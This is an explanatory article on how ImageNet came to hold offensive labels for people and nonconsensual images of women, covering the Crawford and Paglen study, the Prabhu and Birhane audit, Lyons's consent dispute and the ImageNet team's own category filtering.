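# Offensive and misogynistic content in ImageNet: the audits, the removals and the disputes over them

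## How ImageNet was built and how people came to be in it

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web, each filed under a category such as "husky" or "trimaran". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built it, first at Princeton University and later at Stanford, and presented it in 2009 for training and testing programs that recognise what a picture shows. Researchers developed much of modern computer vision with it. Many of the photographs show people, and from 2019 on critics objected to how those people came to be included and how the makers had categorised them. That year Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to slurs and insults among the categories for people. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu, then at the company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, then at University College Dublin, released an audit that found pornographic and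 voyeuristic photographs of women in the part of the dataset that researchers use most. The makers removed most of the categories for people, which led to a further dispute.

Both problems stem from how the team assembled the dataset. It took its categories from a dictionary, collected pictures for them through search engines, and paid people online to remove pictures that did not fit.

### Categories from WordNet, pictures from search engines

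ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton compiled by hand from 1985 on. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that it treats as one concept, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh". Every synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and a place in a hierarchy of "is a" relations, so that a husky is a working dog, which is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Each ImageNet category is one synset. WordNet has around 80,000 synsets for nouns. In *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, about 50 million in all.

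The team took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, so it did not have to devise its own. But WordNet's compilers were recording the English language, which has a great many nouns for people, some of them contemptuous. As a result, dictionary entries for insults became ImageNet categories to be filled with photographs of people.

The first release, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in 12 branches of the hierarchy, including mammals, birds, vehicles, furniture and fruit, but no "person" branch. WordNet also files humankind under mammals, however, so the searches for mammal pictures included people. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a talk about the project, Li (2010) listed the mammal categories whose searches had returned the most pictures. "Humankind" came first with 118,500, ahead of "kitty-cat" with 69,000.

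The team's software automatically sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines, which returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, the team added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), a history of the dataset's versions, points out that the 2009 paper does not name the search engines. For the best-known subset, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the sources as the photo-sharing site Flickr "and other search engines".

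Search engines at that time could not analyse a picture's content and relied mostly on its caption and tags. A photograph therefore became a candidate because somebody had written a certain word next to it, for whatever reason. Deng and colleagues estimated that image search was usually about 10% accurate. Li's figures for mammals averaged 26%, with 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

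### The question put to the workers

In the talk, Li estimated that checking the candidate pictures by hand would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, assuming 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people per picture and two pictures a second. Li told the audience that no graduate student would want to do it. In 2008 the team turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a later review of the dataset by a team that included Li and Deng, workers saw one target concept at a time, with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures. They were asked to click on every picture that contained the concept, whatever else was in it. An early version of the screen told them only to click on the good images.

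To improve accuracy, the team added a quiz to check that workers had read the definition, since a word can have several meanings (a "keyboard" in WordNet can also be a rack for hanging keys). It also had several workers judge each picture and required more votes for harder categories. For every synset, at least ten workers voted on a first sample, and the team used those votes to estimate how likely a given tally was to be right. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. Workers then voted on the remaining candidates until each reached a set level of confidence.

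By the end, over 50,000 workers had gone through over 160 million candidate pictures, according to a post by Yang and colleagues on the ImageNet website. In a retrospective talk, *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) counted 49,000 workers from 167 countries (Li publishes under the name L. Fei-Fei).

The dataset was accurate in the sense the team intended. When Deng and colleagues had an independent group check 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures matched their labels. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors, which is the same rate. However, the 80 categories all came from the mammal and vehicle branches. A stranger given a definition can often tell from a photograph whether an animal is a Burmese cat, but not whether a person is a philanthropist, an example Yang and colleagues use. The voting was supposed to exclude such categories,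 because workers would fail to agree on any picture, but Yang and colleagues found that a considerable number had got through.

### What nobody asked

Nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission at any point in this procedure. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), the audit mentioned above, gives the number of consensual images in ImageNet as zero. This figure is best read as describing the procedure, which left no record of consent for any picture, rather than as the result of a survey of the people shown. The point is not controversial, and the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* on the download site Hugging Face also states that the images include people who did not consent.

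Prabhu and Birhane argue that explicit instructions to the Mechanical Turk workers could have kept out the worst pictures. This seems right for some of them, since workers told to report pornography or photographs taken up a woman's skirt could have done so with little extra effort. But a worker cannot tell from a picture of a sunbather whether she knew about the camera, let alone whether she would agree to be in a dataset. To get that agreement, the ImageNet team would have needed a different source of pictures, and probably could not have collected 14 million of them that way in 2009.

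The workers were also not asked whether a label was fit to apply to a person. When the target concept was an insult, a worker could choose the faces that matched it or choose none, but had no way to say that the category should not exist.

While building ImageNet, the team tried to keep out offensive categories by dropping every synset whose gloss contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This filter depended entirely on how WordNet's compilers had written the glosses, so it missed abusive terms with neutral definitions and harmless-looking synsets with a slur among their synonyms. Ten years later Yang and colleagues went through the 2,832 people categories by hand and judged the wording of 1,593 to be offensive in at least some contexts. Not all of these were failures of the filter, since they include terms for religion or sexual orientation that are not slurs.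 But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter left in racial and sexual slurs.

### ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K

The dataset grew quickly. In May 2010 Li (2010), in *ImageNet Spring 2010 Release announcement*, reported more than 11 million images in 15,500 categories, "ranging from activities, scenes, to objects". The version of fall 2011 reached 21,841 categories, and researchers came to call it ImageNet-21K. It has a large "person" branch. Yet most people who say "ImageNet" mean something much smaller, ImageNet-1K, the set of 1,000 categories that the team put together for a yearly competition, the ImageNet Challenge. (Its other common name, ILSVRC-2012, comes from the competition's full title and the year in which the list of categories became final.)

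| | ImageNet-21K (Fall 2011) | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | 14,197,122 | 1,431,167 |
| People categories | 2,832 | 3 |
| Share of images in people categories | about 8.3% | about 0.3% at most |

Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers chose the 1,000 categories. In 2010 the organisers drew them at random from the synsets then available and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321, mostly because the contest now required programs to locate the object in the picture, which is hard to do with a category like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, and the list has not changed since. No category contains another. The 1,281,167 training pictures come straight from the larger dataset, while the organisers gathered the 50,000 validation and 100,000 test pictures separately by the same method.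 Each picture has one label. The three remaining people categories are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, and their wording has drawn little objection.

ImageNet-1K owes its importance to the 2012 contest. Programs were usually judged by their top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct category was not among the program's five guesses. Luccioni and Crawford give the error of the leading programs in 2011 as around 25%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, and reduced the error to 16%. Neural networks had been out of fashion, and Fei-Fei and Deng list their return among the project's "unexpected outcomes". After AlexNet the field turned to them almost entirely. Researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other tasks, such as captioning pictures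 or recognising human activities, so the dataset influenced many systems that were built for other purposes. It is still heavily used. In August 2026 its Hugging Face page showed about 142,000 downloads over the previous month.

### Subjects and bystanders

Some people are in ImageNet under a people category, because a worker agreed that the photograph showed, for example, a bridegroom. Others appear in photographs of something else, such as the pets, household objects and sports that Yang and colleagues mention.

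Nearly everyone in ImageNet-1K appears in this incidental way. Each category has at most 1,300 training, 50 validation and 100 test images, so the three people categories together hold at most 4,350 images, or about 0.3% of the total. But 17% of all ImageNet-1K images, or more than 240,000, contain at least one face, according to figures that Luccioni and Crawford cite from later work by the ImageNet team.

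People can only be given offensive labels in categories that are about people, so these labels are a problem of ImageNet-21K, which has 2,832 such categories. The voyeuristic photographs are mainly in categories for objects. Prabhu and Birhane, who examined only ImageNet-1K, found them in five clothing categories: bikini, brassiere, miniskirt and two kinds of one-piece swimsuit. A photograph of a bikini usually shows someone wearing it, but in the dataset the garment was the subject and the woman was background. A worker checking the bikini category who selected a covert photograph of a sunbather was following the instructions correctly.

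Cleaning up the people categories therefore does little about the problem in the rest of ImageNet. In a post in September 2019, the year before the audit appeared, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that much remained to be done outside the "person" branch, but thought the problem there was "likely (or at least hopefully)" smaller.

### The audit's two dates

Prabhu and Birhane first posted the audit as a preprint, a paper made public ahead of formal publication, in June 2020, and revised it in late July. The formal version, *Large Image Datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021), appeared in the proceedings of the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, held in January 2021. It is the same study as the preprint, which is cited as Prabhu and Birhane (2020). The names are reversed, but the preprint marks the two as equal contributors, so the order implies no ranking. The earlier date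 is more useful for following events, because by the July revision, press coverage of the preprint had already led the curators of 80 Million Tiny Images, another dataset it criticised, to withdraw that dataset altogether.

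## The labels given to people: Crawford and Paglen's 2019 study

Few researchers used ImageNet-21K's people categories, which attracted little public attention for ten years. That changed in September 2019, when Crawford and Paglen (2019) described in *Excavating AI* what they had found in the labels and the pictures filed under them. The AI Now Institute at New York University published the essay online. It accompanied both "Training Humans", an exhibition of pictures from AI datasets at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and ImageNet Roulette, a website that used the same categories to label its visitors' photographs.

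Crawford and Paglen had spent two years studying hundreds of image collections, using a method they call an "archeology of datasets". They examine a collection's hierarchy of categories, then single categories, then individual pictures. They chose their examples and did not count the offensive labels, so the essay shows that such labels existed and had photographs of real people under them, but not how common they were. The ImageNet team counted them in its own review. Readers could not easily check the examples because the team had taken the pictures of people offline in January 2019. Crawford and Paglen had made a backup copy, and a list of the pictures' original web addresses was still available.

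### Kinds of label

The essay gives most of the labels in long lists, but they fall into five rough groups:

- Sexual insults for women. A photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini had the label "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop". "Jezebel" was another category.
- Racial terms. Ordinary names for nationalities, such as "Nigerian" and "Yemeni", were categories in the same way as racist terms, such as "mul****".
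- Judgements of character. A child wearing sunglasses was a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a man eating a sandwich was a "selfish person".
- Disability and illness. The categories included "spastic" and "schizophrenic".
- States that no photograph can show. "Debtor" was a category, and a young woman lying on a beach towel was a "kleptomaniac".

The groups overlap, and the objection to each is slightly different. An insult is wrong whoever is in the picture. "Debtor" is an acceptable word, and some of the people under it may have been in debt, but nobody could have known that from looking at them. Crawford and Paglen's clearest example is harmless. ImageNet had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although a promotion doesn't change how a person looks.

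Some of the offence came from the hierarchy that ImageNet inherited from WordNet. ImageNet placed the category "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". A filter for rude words would not remove "bisexual", so it would still be classified as a kind of sensualist.

Some of the essay's examples are weaker than others. Crawford and Paglen complain that a photograph of a toddler in dirty, tattered clothes clutching a soot-stained doll is labelled simply "toy". But the label is correct, because the doll is a toy and the workers were checking only for the target concept, not describing the child. One can still object that a child in such circumstances became background in a dataset, but that objection is about consent rather than labelling.

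Crawford and Paglen also report that the largest people categories are "gal" (1,664 images), "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). They see the beginnings of "a worldview" in these figures, which seems too much to read into them. The four categories are within 50 images of each other, and their order depends on how many pictures the search engines returned and how many of those the workers accepted. All four are unusually large, since about 1.2 million pictures in 2,833 categories (Crawford and Paglen count one more than Yang and colleagues do) gives an average of a little over 400. But a large category may just be one whose pictures were easy to find and agree on.

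### From noun to judgement

Crawford and Paglen think the trouble goes deeper than a list of bad words. Their argument has four steps.

1. Nouns range from the concrete to the abstract, and from the descriptive to the judgmental. "Apple" names something one can see, "health" is more abstract, and "loser" expresses somebody's opinion of a person.
2. ImageNet treats all these nouns alike. Each one becomes a category with pictures that are supposed to show it, so being a loser appears as a visible fact, like being an apple.
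3. Training a program on the dataset then assumes that the pictures in a category share some visual pattern, and that statistics can find it. There has to be a look that losers have and farmers do not.
4. The program applies the pattern to photographs it has never seen. It repeats the original judgement about new people, and the result looks like the output of a neutral technical process.

Crawford and Paglen compare this labelling to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces. They conclude that datasets are "political interventions" and that none is built from a neutral standpoint. On this view, deleting the offensive terms does not solve the underlying problem.

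The argument is convincing for words like "loser" and "debtor", and the makers of ImageNet concede a good part of it. Yang and colleagues write that grading a label as safe means only that its wording is inoffensive, not that inferring it from a picture is possible, useful or ethical.

These examples support the general conclusion less well. The label "debtor" fails because a photograph doesn't show whether someone is in debt, whereas it usually does show whether someone is a scuba diver. If that is the difference, removing categories like "debtor" would fix much of the problem. Crawford and Paglen reply, in effect, that the choice of pictures is skewed by gender, race, age and disability even under a neutral label. This is plausible and could be tested by counting who appears under "trumpeter" or "tennis player", but the essay gives no such figures.

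### How ImageNet Roulette worked

ImageNet Roulette showed the public the fourth step. Leif Ryge, a developer at Paglen's studio, wrote the software, which used Caffe, an open-source toolkit for neural networks from the University of California, Berkeley, to train a classifier on the people categories alone. According to the site's page, *ImageNet Roulette* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019), the makers first dropped proper nouns and every category with fewer than 100 pictures, which left over 2,500 labels. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, one program looked for faces and passed any it found to the classifier. The visitor got the photograph back with a box around the face and a label. If the program found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene. The page warned that the results were regularly "racist, misogynistic and cruel", and stated that the site did not store the photographs.

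Many results on the page were merely odd, such as "nonsmoker", "psycholinguist" and "grinner: a person who grins". Others were unpleasant. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American, uploaded a smiling photograph and got "wrongdoer" and "offender", according to a New York Times article that The New Daily (2019) carried as *'Nerd', 'non-smoker', 'wrongdoer'*. Ryan Broderick, a white reporter, got "first offender". In BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*, he traced the label up the hierarchy through "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender" to "bad person".

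The site labelled both a white man and a black man as criminals, so those labels alone do not show racial bias. Better evidence comes from users whom the site described only by race. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, contrasts an editor at the Verge, who was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", with a black user who reported getting only words for black people, some of them racist, whatever picture he tried. Broderick also noticed that the site gave him and his editor, both white, labels unrelated to race, while it classified many people of colour solely by ethnicity. Nobody published a count of results by race, so this evidence rests on what users chose to post, and people are more likely to post a shocking label than a dull one.

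ImageNet also had a category "White", so the pattern, if it was real, needs another explanation. People who caption photographs may mention race more often when the subject is not white, in which case a search based on captions would have found more pictures for the other racial categories. This is a guess, but it fits how the team collected the pictures. Ruiz instead attributes the results to the prejudices of the low-paid workers who sorted the pictures. The workers may have contributed, but they did not choose the words or the candidate pictures.

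The site's design probably made the results worse too. Its makers say they trained the classifier on the pictures in each category, but in use it received only a face. If the training pictures were whole photographs, the classifier had learned from uniforms, tools and surroundings that were missing from the face images. It could also assign only labels for people. Broderick concluded that the site produced mostly gibberish. Crawford and Paglen published no accuracy figures, and good ones would have weakened their argument that nobody can classify people in this way.

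At one point the site was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour, according to the New York Times report. Paglen told Axios for *The world through AI's eye* that it was getting over a million visits a day. Crawford and Paglen took it offline on 27 September 2019, shortly after the ImageNet team announced that it would remove many of the pictures. They kept it as an installation in the Milan exhibition.

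The site applied the slurs to people who had come to play with a viral app. The makers write that they struggled with this and decided it was better for people to see the terms than to accept them tacitly. Kima tweeted that he did not find his labels particularly funny, but also thought the project did "a pretty good job of showing what the problem is".

### The objection that ImageNet is for objects

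Axios reported that some AI researchers, whom it did not name, complained that ImageNet Roulette gave a false impression of the dataset. It added that ImageNet is mostly for detecting objects. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, published in WIRED, Barber (2019) similarly wrote that researchers rarely use the vast majority of the labels for people. A spokesperson for the ImageNet team told BuzzFeed News that the dataset was meant to help computers identify generic objects, "for example a microwave, zebra or fountain".

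Crawford and Paglen acknowledge in their essay that researchers typically used ImageNet for objects and rarely discussed the people categories at conferences, and Crawford repeated the point on Twitter while the site was going viral. They defend the study on the grounds that the labelled photographs had been publicly available for a decade, and that companies now sort people in similar ways in datasets that, unlike ImageNet, outsiders cannot inspect.

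The critics are right about what the site shows. A classifier trained only on the people categories will return labels from those categories, and its makers built it for that purpose. Most programs trained on ImageNet used ImageNet-1K, which does not include the label "loser", so they cannot apply it to anyone. Crawford and Paglen name no system in use that was trained on the people categories. Some of the press coverage blurred this distinction. Ruiz, for example, moved directly from the site's results to the use of facial recognition by police, employers and schools, although the article gives no evidence that any of them used these labels.

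Crawford and Paglen also write, incorrectly, that the competition subset left out the "person" category "for reasons that will soon become obvious", by which they seem to mean the offensive labels. The subset, ImageNet-1K, has three people categories. This is a far smaller share than in the full dataset, where people categories make up about 13%, so the organisers may well have avoided them, but the essay gives no evidence of why.

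The objection succeeds against ImageNet Roulette as a demonstration of how AI systems classify people, but it doesn't justify the labels or weaken the essay's findings about the dataset. A university's website showed the photograph of the woman in the bikini under the word "slut", and this wronged her whether or not anybody trained a program on the image.

### Lyons on consent and accuracy

Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, objected to Crawford and Paglen's use of photographs he had helped make. He, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba created the set, called JAFFE, in 1996. It shows ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen showed more than a hundred of the pictures in Milan, and used the set again in January 2020 for "Making Faces", an event that the fashion house Prada held at a Paris restaurant. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020)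 objects that nobody asked the women for permission. They had agreed to non-commercial scientific research, and the terms for downloading JAFFE limited its use to that.

Visitors and press photographers took pictures of the exhibitions, which then spread over social media and news sites. One of the women, by then a professional with a public profile, was dismayed to learn from Lyons that Getty Images was selling a photograph that clearly showed her face. Lyons got the agency to withdraw it after several days of emails and phone calls, but could not undo the spread of the other pictures. A JAFFE face had also been the essay's website icon for about 11 months, so it appeared whenever somebody shared the link.

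Lyons quotes a letter in which the Fondazione Prada replied that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research, and an interview in which Crawford said that anyone who recognised a face in the exhibition could have it removed, which she called "a freedom and a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Neither reply is persuasive, because the exhibition charged for tickets and sold a catalogue, and an offer of removal is of little use to a woman in Japan who does not know that her face is on a wall in Milan. Paglen told Ruiz that the exhibition was meant to show how such images continue a long tradition of photographing people without their consent. That aim explains the choice of pictures, but it could also have been a reason to ask the women first.

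Lyons has a stake as a maker of JAFFE, and acknowledges it. The charge of a double standard still seems fair, because Crawford and Paglen had criticised ImageNet's makers for taking people's photographs without their knowledge.

A second complaint is that the essay misrepresents JAFFE, a set of face pictures it uses to explain how training sets work before turning to ImageNet. The essay says that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions and that it assumes, among other things, that a person's expression has a fixed relationship to her true emotional state. Lyons (2021) answers the passage line by line in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* and calls it a straw man. The makers of JAFFE wanted to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, and trained no program for that study. They had 60 observers rate how strongly each face expressed each of six emotions, and a file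 that comes with the pictures includes a warning that expressions are always mixtures. Only a quarter of the faces posed as fear got their highest rating for fear.

Lyons is right about the purpose but less clearly right about the assumptions, because JAFFE later became a common test set for programs that classify expressions, and he co-authored the first such study. A researcher who trains a program on the posed labels and ignores the ratings treats each face as an example of one emotion. The essay's criticism fits that later use better than the people who made the set.

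Crawford and Paglen republished the essay almost unchanged in 2021, including in the journal *AI & Society*. That November the journal issued *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021), which reports that the editor had removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The correction cites a paper by Lyons about JAFFE but not Lyons's criticism of the essay, and it lists no change to the assumptions that the essay attributes to JAFFE.

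Lyons rightly suggests that such a basic mistake is a reason to scrutinise the rest of the essay, but its account of ImageNet holds up better than its account of JAFFE. Lyons does not dispute the ImageNet labels, and credits Crawford and Paglen's project with making "bizarre and demeaning" ones widely known. The ImageNet team also independently reviewed the same categories and judged more than half of them unsafe.

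## The ImageNet team's own review of its people categories

The ImageNet team went through all 2,832 people categories and counted the offensive ones, whereas Crawford and Paglen picked examples. Kaiyu Yang and Klint Qinami, graduate students at Princeton, did the review with Li, Deng and Olga Russakovsky. They started in September 2018, a year before Crawford and Paglen's essay appeared, and submitted a paper for peer review in August 2019. They summarised the results on the ImageNet website on 17 September 2019 and presented the paper at a conference on fairness in computing in January 2020.

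The ImageNet team asked whether a category's wording was offensive, whether people could picture what the word described, and who appeared in the pictures. People answered the first two questions from words and definitions alone, without looking at any photographs, so a category with an acceptable name could pass whatever pictures it held.

### Grading the words

Twelve graduate students from the team's department graded the wording of the categories. According to Yang and colleagues, the students came from four countries and included men, women and "a handful of racial groups". Each student got a spreadsheet listing categories with their synonyms and WordNet definitions, and marked each one 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe.

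The team called a category offensive if it offends in any context, as a racial slur or a profanity does, and sensitive if it can offend when misapplied. Its examples of sensitive categories were words for ethnicity or nationality ("Russian"), politics or religion ("Republican", "Christian"), and sex, gender or sexual orientation ("Woman", "Transgender"). Words with negative connotations, such as "thief" and "underling", were also sensitive. Students judged these words by whether they would dislike being called one.

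The team wanted "100% precision" for the safe grade, meaning that no unsafe category should receive it, even if many harmless ones were left out. It told students to choose sensitive or offensive if they were in doubt or could think of any reason against including a word. Every category in the spreadsheet started as a 0, so any that a student skipped would count as offensive. The students also had to read the definitions, because a word like "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of no importance, and only the first meaning is safe.

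Yang and colleagues do not say how many students graded each category or how any disagreements were to be settled. The instructions refer to "your given sheet", which suggests that the team divided the list and that a single student graded most categories. If so, most categories had no disagreements to settle, but also no second grader to check the student's judgement.

| Grade | Examples | Categories |
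|---|---|---|
| Offensive | racial and sexual slurs, profanity | 438 |
| Sensitive | orphan, separatist, Zen Buddhist | 1,155 |
| Safe | beekeeper, demographer, vegetarian | 1,239 |

The split between offensive and sensitive categories comes from Ruiz, who reported it from the team's statement in September 2019. The paper and the current version of the post give only the total of 1,593 unsafe categories. The split does fit the rest of the study. According to the post, the team went on to rate 2,394 safe and sensitive categories, which equals all 2,832 people categories minus the 438 offensive ones.

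Nearly three quarters of the unsafe categories were graded only sensitive, and many of those are ordinary words that a cautious student could imagine somebody objecting to. The 438 offensive categories include negative descriptions as well as slurs. Yang and colleagues' post gives "racist" as an example, although their instructions put "thief" under sensitive. The boundary between the two grades was therefore blurred, but this didn't affect the outcome because the team decided to remove both.

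The students probably also graded some offensive categories as safe. Luccioni and Crawford list "epileptic" and "amoralist" among the categories that the team removed because they were hard to picture. If that is right, the students had graded both as safe, although "amoralist" seems to fail the test of whether one would like to be called it. The team treated the safe grade as temporary, because words change in meaning and in their power to offend, and planned to let website visitors report further categories.

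The team cautions that it is not necessarily possible or ethical to infer a safe label from a photograph. The students could not have judged this, because the team had told them to assume that every label was recognisable from a picture. Yang and colleagues write that each application needs its own ethical assessment. They give the example of a program that identifies swimmers to monitor their safety, which might be justified. A program that identified swimmers for some other reason would need a separate assessment, even though it used the same safe label.

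### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

Some words, such as "philanthropist", are harmless but useless as labels for photographs. To find them, the team used a measure from psychology called imageability, "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Psychologists usually ask people to rate words from 1 to 7. The team asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate each category from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), and showed them its synonyms and definition. It gave them "swimmer" and "ballet dancer" as examples of a 5, and "liar" and "perfectionist" as examples of a 1. It placed "professor" in between, because professors may have features in common but can also look very different.

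To catch careless workers, the team mixed in questions from a set of 20 with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "Utopian" (1). If a worker's root-mean-square error on these questions was 2.0 or more, the team threw out all of that worker's ratings. Somebody who answered 3 every time would be off by 2 on each question and would therefore be excluded.

The number of ratings per category depended on how much the workers agreed. Once a category had at least four ratings, the team compared the latest three with the earlier ones, and stopped collecting ratings if all three lay within one standard deviation of the earlier average. Otherwise it collected another rating and checked again. Each category received 8.8 ratings on average, and its final score was the average of all its ratings. Workers largely agreed that a nurse is easy to picture and an "irreligionist" is not, but their ratings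 of "host" and "waltzer" varied widely.

Yang and colleagues reported in September 2019 that the 2,394 safe and sensitive categories had a median score of 2.36, and that only 219 scored above 4. The 2020 paper's figures differ because they cover only the 1,239 safe categories, which had a median of 2.60 and included 158 that scored 4 or more. If both sets of figures come from the same ratings, at least 61 sensitive categories were easy to picture, and the team rejected those only for their wording.

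The team set the threshold at 4 after looking through the results, and noted that other researchers could choose a different one. "Cashier" (4.20) is above the threshold, while "bookworm" (3.77), "folk dancer" and "hobbyist" (1.20) are below it. A lower threshold would have kept many more than 158 categories.

Some of the imageability scores are oddly high. "Daughter" scored the maximum 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although every woman is a daughter and nothing in a photograph shows that a woman has a sibling. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers thought of their own daughters or sisters. Imageability measures whether a word brings a picture to mind, but a dataset needs words that people can check against a picture. The team recognised this mismatch and used imageability because psychologists had already worked out how to measure it.

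Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. This matters less, because workers who do not know a word are also more likely to pick the wrong pictures for it.

### From 2,832 categories to 158

The team applied the imageability threshold only to categories that had already passed as safe, so the two filters work in sequence.

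| Step | Categories removed | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people categories | | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Remove offensive and sensitive wording | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Remove imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

About 6% of the people categories remain, with about 11% of the images. ImageNet (2021), which announced the filtered dataset, reported that 2,702 categories had been removed. But the whole dataset went from 21,841 categories to 19,167, a difference of 2,674, which is the sum of 1,593 and 1,081. The 2,702 figure is probably a mistake.

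The category "scuba diver", for example, passed both filters. It counted as safe because the word is not an insult and has nothing to do with origin, religion or sexuality, and workers then gave it the highest possible imageability score, 5.0. "Orphan" was removed because the term itself was considered sensitive. "Vegetarian" counted as safe but failed the second filter because workers found it hard to picture.

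Scuba diver is also one of the three people categories in ImageNet-1K, the part of ImageNet that most researchers use. The other two passed as well, with scores of 5.0 for bridegroom and 4.6 for baseball player, so the review changed nothing in ImageNet-1K.

Yang and colleagues also had doubts about some of the categories that remained. They asked whether "Queen of England" is an acceptable category for a recognition program, and whether "bridegroom" carries cultural assumptions. They also wondered whether "basketball player" would be better replaced by a description of a person interacting with a basketball, which would describe what the person is doing in the photograph without claiming anything about who they are.

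### How "Bahamian" came to mean a costume

The team's best example of why hard-to-picture categories do harm is "Bahamian", a native or inhabitant of the Bahamas. The pictures mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, though nobody chose to present them this way.

1. The search engines returned the most visually distinctive pictures for the word. A photograph of a Bahamian accountant at a desk is unlikely to have "Bahamian" in its caption, while a photograph of a costumed dancer at a festival may well have.
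2. The workers then had to confirm that each picture showed a Bahamian. They could not tell this from an ordinary photograph, so they agreed only on the costumes.

ImageNet's main protection against errors, requiring more agreement for harder categories, made the second step worse, because here a stricter vote removes images of ordinary people first. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing. In *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020), an article from Princeton's engineering school, Yang said that workers feel pressure to select something and that their selections "tend to be the ones with distinctive or stereotypical features".

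A program trained on pictures of Bahamians in costume would learn to recognise the costume, and would miss nearly all Bahamians when they weren't wearing it. A check like the one that found 99.7% of ImageNet's labels accurate would not detect this problem, because the people in the pictures may all be Bahamians.

The team's instructions treat nationalities as sensitive, so "Bahamian" should have dropped out because of its wording, regardless of its imageability. The same process also affected categories that the team kept. "Mother" (imageability 4.3) consists mainly of women holding children, and "beekeeper" (4.6) of people with bees. A search engine would rarely return a photograph of a beekeeper on holiday, and a worker could hardly confirm that the person was a beekeeper. The filters remove the worst cases, where the word has no typical appearance, and leave the milder ones.

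### What a program could learn from the categories

The team also tested whether a program more easily recognises images of categories that are easy to picture. It chose 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 images each, none of them contained in another, and drew 1,000 images from each. From each category, it used 700 images to train a standard neural network, ResNet34, 100 to monitor the training and 200 to test the network.

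The network chose the right category for 55.9% of the test images. Its accuracy was 63.8% for categories with an imageability of 4 or more, and 53.0% for the others. The correlation between a category's imageability and the network's accuracy was weak but statistically significant (0.23), with imageability accounting for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

The network was right 53.0% of the time, while random guessing among 143 categories would be right 0.7% of the time, so it had learned strong visual patterns even in categories that people cannot picture. This bears on Crawford and Paglen's argument that training on a label such as "loser" assumes that losers look alike. The pictures in an ImageNet category often did look alike, but that could be because of how the team had collected them.

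"Ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times, is the clearest case. Its imageability was 2.5, yet the network recognised it with 89% accuracy. The search had returned many pictures of ancient artefacts, and workers who had not read the definition accepted them, so the network could score well just by telling old objects from living people. "Conversational partner" (imageability 1.8) had an accuracy of only 20.5%, as one would expect, because its pictures showed people talking but varied so much.

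Accuracy can also be low for reasons unrelated to appearance. The network got only 40% of the bridegrooms right, partly because ImageNet had two categories called "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man at his own wedding. Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat accuracy as a reliable measure of how visual a category is. If anything, a high score on a category like "Ancient" is a cause for concern, because a program that easily learns a stereotype will also repeat it.

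### Gender, skin colour and age

The last part of the review examined the demographics of the people in the pictures. The team started from the attributes that US anti-discrimination law protects, which include religion, disability, national origin and military history, and decided that only gender, skin colour and age could be visible in a photograph. Of the 158 remaining categories, 139 had at least 100 images. The team drew 100 images at random from each of these, 13,900 in total, and had Mechanical Turk workers annotate them for those three attributes.

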